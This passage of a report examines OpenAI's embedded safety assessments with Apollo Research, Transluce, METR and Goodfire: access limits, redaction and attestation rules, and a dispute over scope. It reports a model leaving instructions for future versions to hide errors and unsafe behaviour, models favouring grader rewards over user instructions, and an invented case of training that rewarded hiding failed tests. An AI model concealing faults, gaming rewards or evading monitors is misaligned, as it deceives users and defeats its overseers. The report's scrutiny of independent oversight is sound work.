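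Two of them have described dealings with evaluators. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised much more, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer.

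The public record does not establish what the three researchers shared, with whom, whether the terms of the collaboration allowed it, or whether OpenAI dismissed them for helping evaluators. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a safety organisation. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, particularly if they don't know what their former colleagues did wrong.

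Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Korbak and his two former colleagues later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge.

### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements on 16 November. The table also draws on the assessors' announcements. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Reinforcement learning is the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

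| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
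| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | Two reports, with confidential information redacted | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings, after redactions | Some findings as the work progresses |

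In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how models misbehave and said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. The two sides have also preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

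Because METR had published its proposal, readers could compare what it wanted with what OpenAI gave it. Few evaluators publish their requests before negotiating, so a developer can usually reject part of a proposal without outsiders learning what it rejected.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce should see more models and learn how test results influence release decisions.

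Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its analysis to improve their models. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire has promised the public less than Apollo or Transluce has.

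### How far this falls short of the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

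OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. Since the accord leaves access to negotiation, OpenAI could honour it and still fall well short of Altman's promise.

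There is a reasonable case for narrow assignments, since a small team with one question and several months may produce better evidence than a team that can look anywhere but has to finish in days. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the AI agents they needed to get through the transcripts often missed key details or were wrong.

But OpenAI has to agree to each question, so it can steer assessors away from subjects it would rather avoid. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Amodei had wanted embedded evaluators to do that.

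### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo Research planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months, with access limited by agreed rules. It had already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Their joint research also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over users' instructions.

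OpenAI had found a related problem itself. During training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To find out why a model does this, an evaluator needs to know which behaviour the training rewarded.

Apollo planned to test its four claims about subversion in two stages and publish two reports. One would cover training incentives, and the other evaluations, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. For the work on training, OpenAI would supply code, data and records of rewards and reasoning, and let Apollo query checkpoints.

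The main limits are:

- **Scope:** access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.
- **Withholding:** OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.
- **Staff:** Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names.
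- **Records:** Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's computers, according to Infobae.
- **Redaction:** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Mother Jones reports that "in many cases" OpenAI can approve each member of the outside teams. Transluce confirms this for its own staff, but it is less clear whether OpenAI also had to approve the six members of Apollo's team.

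The promise not to hide bad news is useful but hard to enforce. If a record showed that a new training method had taught a model to conceal mistakes, OpenAI could still withhold the record as intellectual property.

Technical infeasibility is also open to interpretation, since it could mean that records no longer exist or only that they would take weeks to find. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access could lead OpenAI to search harder, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face investigators reported missing transcripts.

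### The attestation rule

Under the attestation rule, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

In an invented example, an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding failed tests, and that the team left the fault in place for two weeks.

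| What happens next | What Apollo may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms the account | The account, with OpenAI's confirmation |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the fault in the training records | What the records establish, and that OpenAI declined |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo cannot find the records | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits the conclusions |

In the last case, the engineer's account stays out of the report. Readers might learn that Apollo could not determine whether training had rewarded concealment, but they would not learn that an employee had said it had. They would also struggle to judge OpenAI's decision, because the engineer may have misremembered and OpenAI should not confirm something it believes to be false.

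The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an attestation, unlike a casual remark, puts the company on record. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth ahead of safety, so its lawyers might hesitate to approve a damaging statement even if they believed it was true.

How much the rule restricts Apollo depends on its access to records. With full training logs, Apollo could check much of what employees say without OpenAI's help. If it sees only a few logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation more often, so limiting Apollo's access also gives OpenAI more influence over which employee statements reach the public.

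The restrictions on conversations may matter even more. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to additional people. That helps when Apollo already knows whom to ask for, but an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing would probably not contact an assessor, especially after the October dismissals. Approved employees have more protection because the company has authorised them to talk.

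### The December dispute

By 4 December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had written on social media that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Infobae, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting and a database of AI safety news, said this part was reinforcement learning.

Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks.

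Meinke and Chen agree on more than their language suggests, since Chen confirmed that the training in question was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run by computing power. They disagree about whether that run is the whole assessment, as Meinke says, or only the start, as Chen's reference to "initial access" implies. Since Apollo's work has two stages, OpenAI could reasonably begin by giving it less access than it will eventually need.

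Still, OpenAI had announced more than a single run even for the first stage. It promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", as well as training data, evaluation results and records of its attempts to correct behaviour. OpenAI could choose a small set and still meet the description "selected", but "models" is hard to read as meaning only one.

Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that Apollo was getting less access than OpenAI had announced, which was already less than Altman had pledged. They thought this was too little for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to, and expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

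That prediction is plausible if Meinke's description is right. From one reinforcement learning run, Apollo could learn whether the run rewarded subversion and examine whether subversive reasoning was visible in it. It would learn little about other models or earlier stages of training. Apollo also could not establish from training records that models behaved well when OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work. If the transcripts Chen mentioned include internal use, Apollo could begin checking that claim too, but he is not reported to have said whether they do.

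METR's first assignment also covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, apparently the same one. Two teams examining one run could catch each other's mistakes but would leave the same things unexamined.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by Infobae. OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. METR, Goodfire and Transluce either declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond. An outsider would need to see the agreed scope, Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers to tell whether OpenAI has broken the agreement, interpreted it narrowly or not yet finished granting access.

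Apollo knew from the start that the pilot's terms were limited. It called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News, and EconoTimes reports that it had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Meinke's complaint is therefore about how OpenAI was applying terms that Apollo had already accepted as a compromise.

Chen's objection to the timing has some merit, because a developer may be less willing to negotiate if it expects each disagreement to become public. But if Apollo had waited for its final report, readers would have learned of the problem after the work was over, when OpenAI could no longer fix it by giving Apollo more access.

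### What the disclosure terms would reveal

The terms for Apollo and Transluce would make several kinds of refusal public, but they are weaker when OpenAI chooses people or keeps a model internal.

| Event | What the public would probably learn |
|---|---|
| OpenAI declines Transluce's request for more access | The request, the answer and its effect on the conclusions |
| OpenAI declines a request from Apollo | Which questions Apollo could not assess, though perhaps not each request |
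| OpenAI declines an attestation | That it declined, and how this limited Apollo's work |
| OpenAI redacts important evidence | How the redaction affected the conclusions, but not the evidence |
| OpenAI rejects a proposed Transluce team member | Possibly nothing |
| Transluce finds a fault in a model used only inside OpenAI | Nothing from Transluce's report |

Transluce has committed to reporting both approved and declined requests, which would produce a record similar to the one the European AI Office has asked about. If Apollo had made the same commitment in December and acted on it, readers could have compared its requests with OpenAI's replies instead of choosing between Meinke's summary and Chen's. But Transluce has promised this information with its final report, and its six weeks at OpenAI end around mid-January 2027.

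The commitment also has gaps. It covers only requests for more access made during the assessment, so Transluce could leave out any access it requested but did not get before signing. It also does not clearly require Transluce to report when OpenAI rejects a researcher for the team, whether for a real conflict of interest or for past criticism of the company.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because the risk of harm before release is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its public report can cover only released models. OpenAI decided this autumn not to release its next Astra model because of safety concerns. If Transluce tested that model and found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous behaviour, the public report could not include the result while the model remained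 internal.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, which could overrule OpenAI's managers. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and outsiders would still not see what it had read.

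As with METR's team at Anthropic, the public announcements at least make it harder for an assessment to disappear unnoticed. Apollo did not say when its four-month pilot would start. Even if it had started on the day of the announcement, it would have run until mid-March 2027. No date for the final report has been made public.
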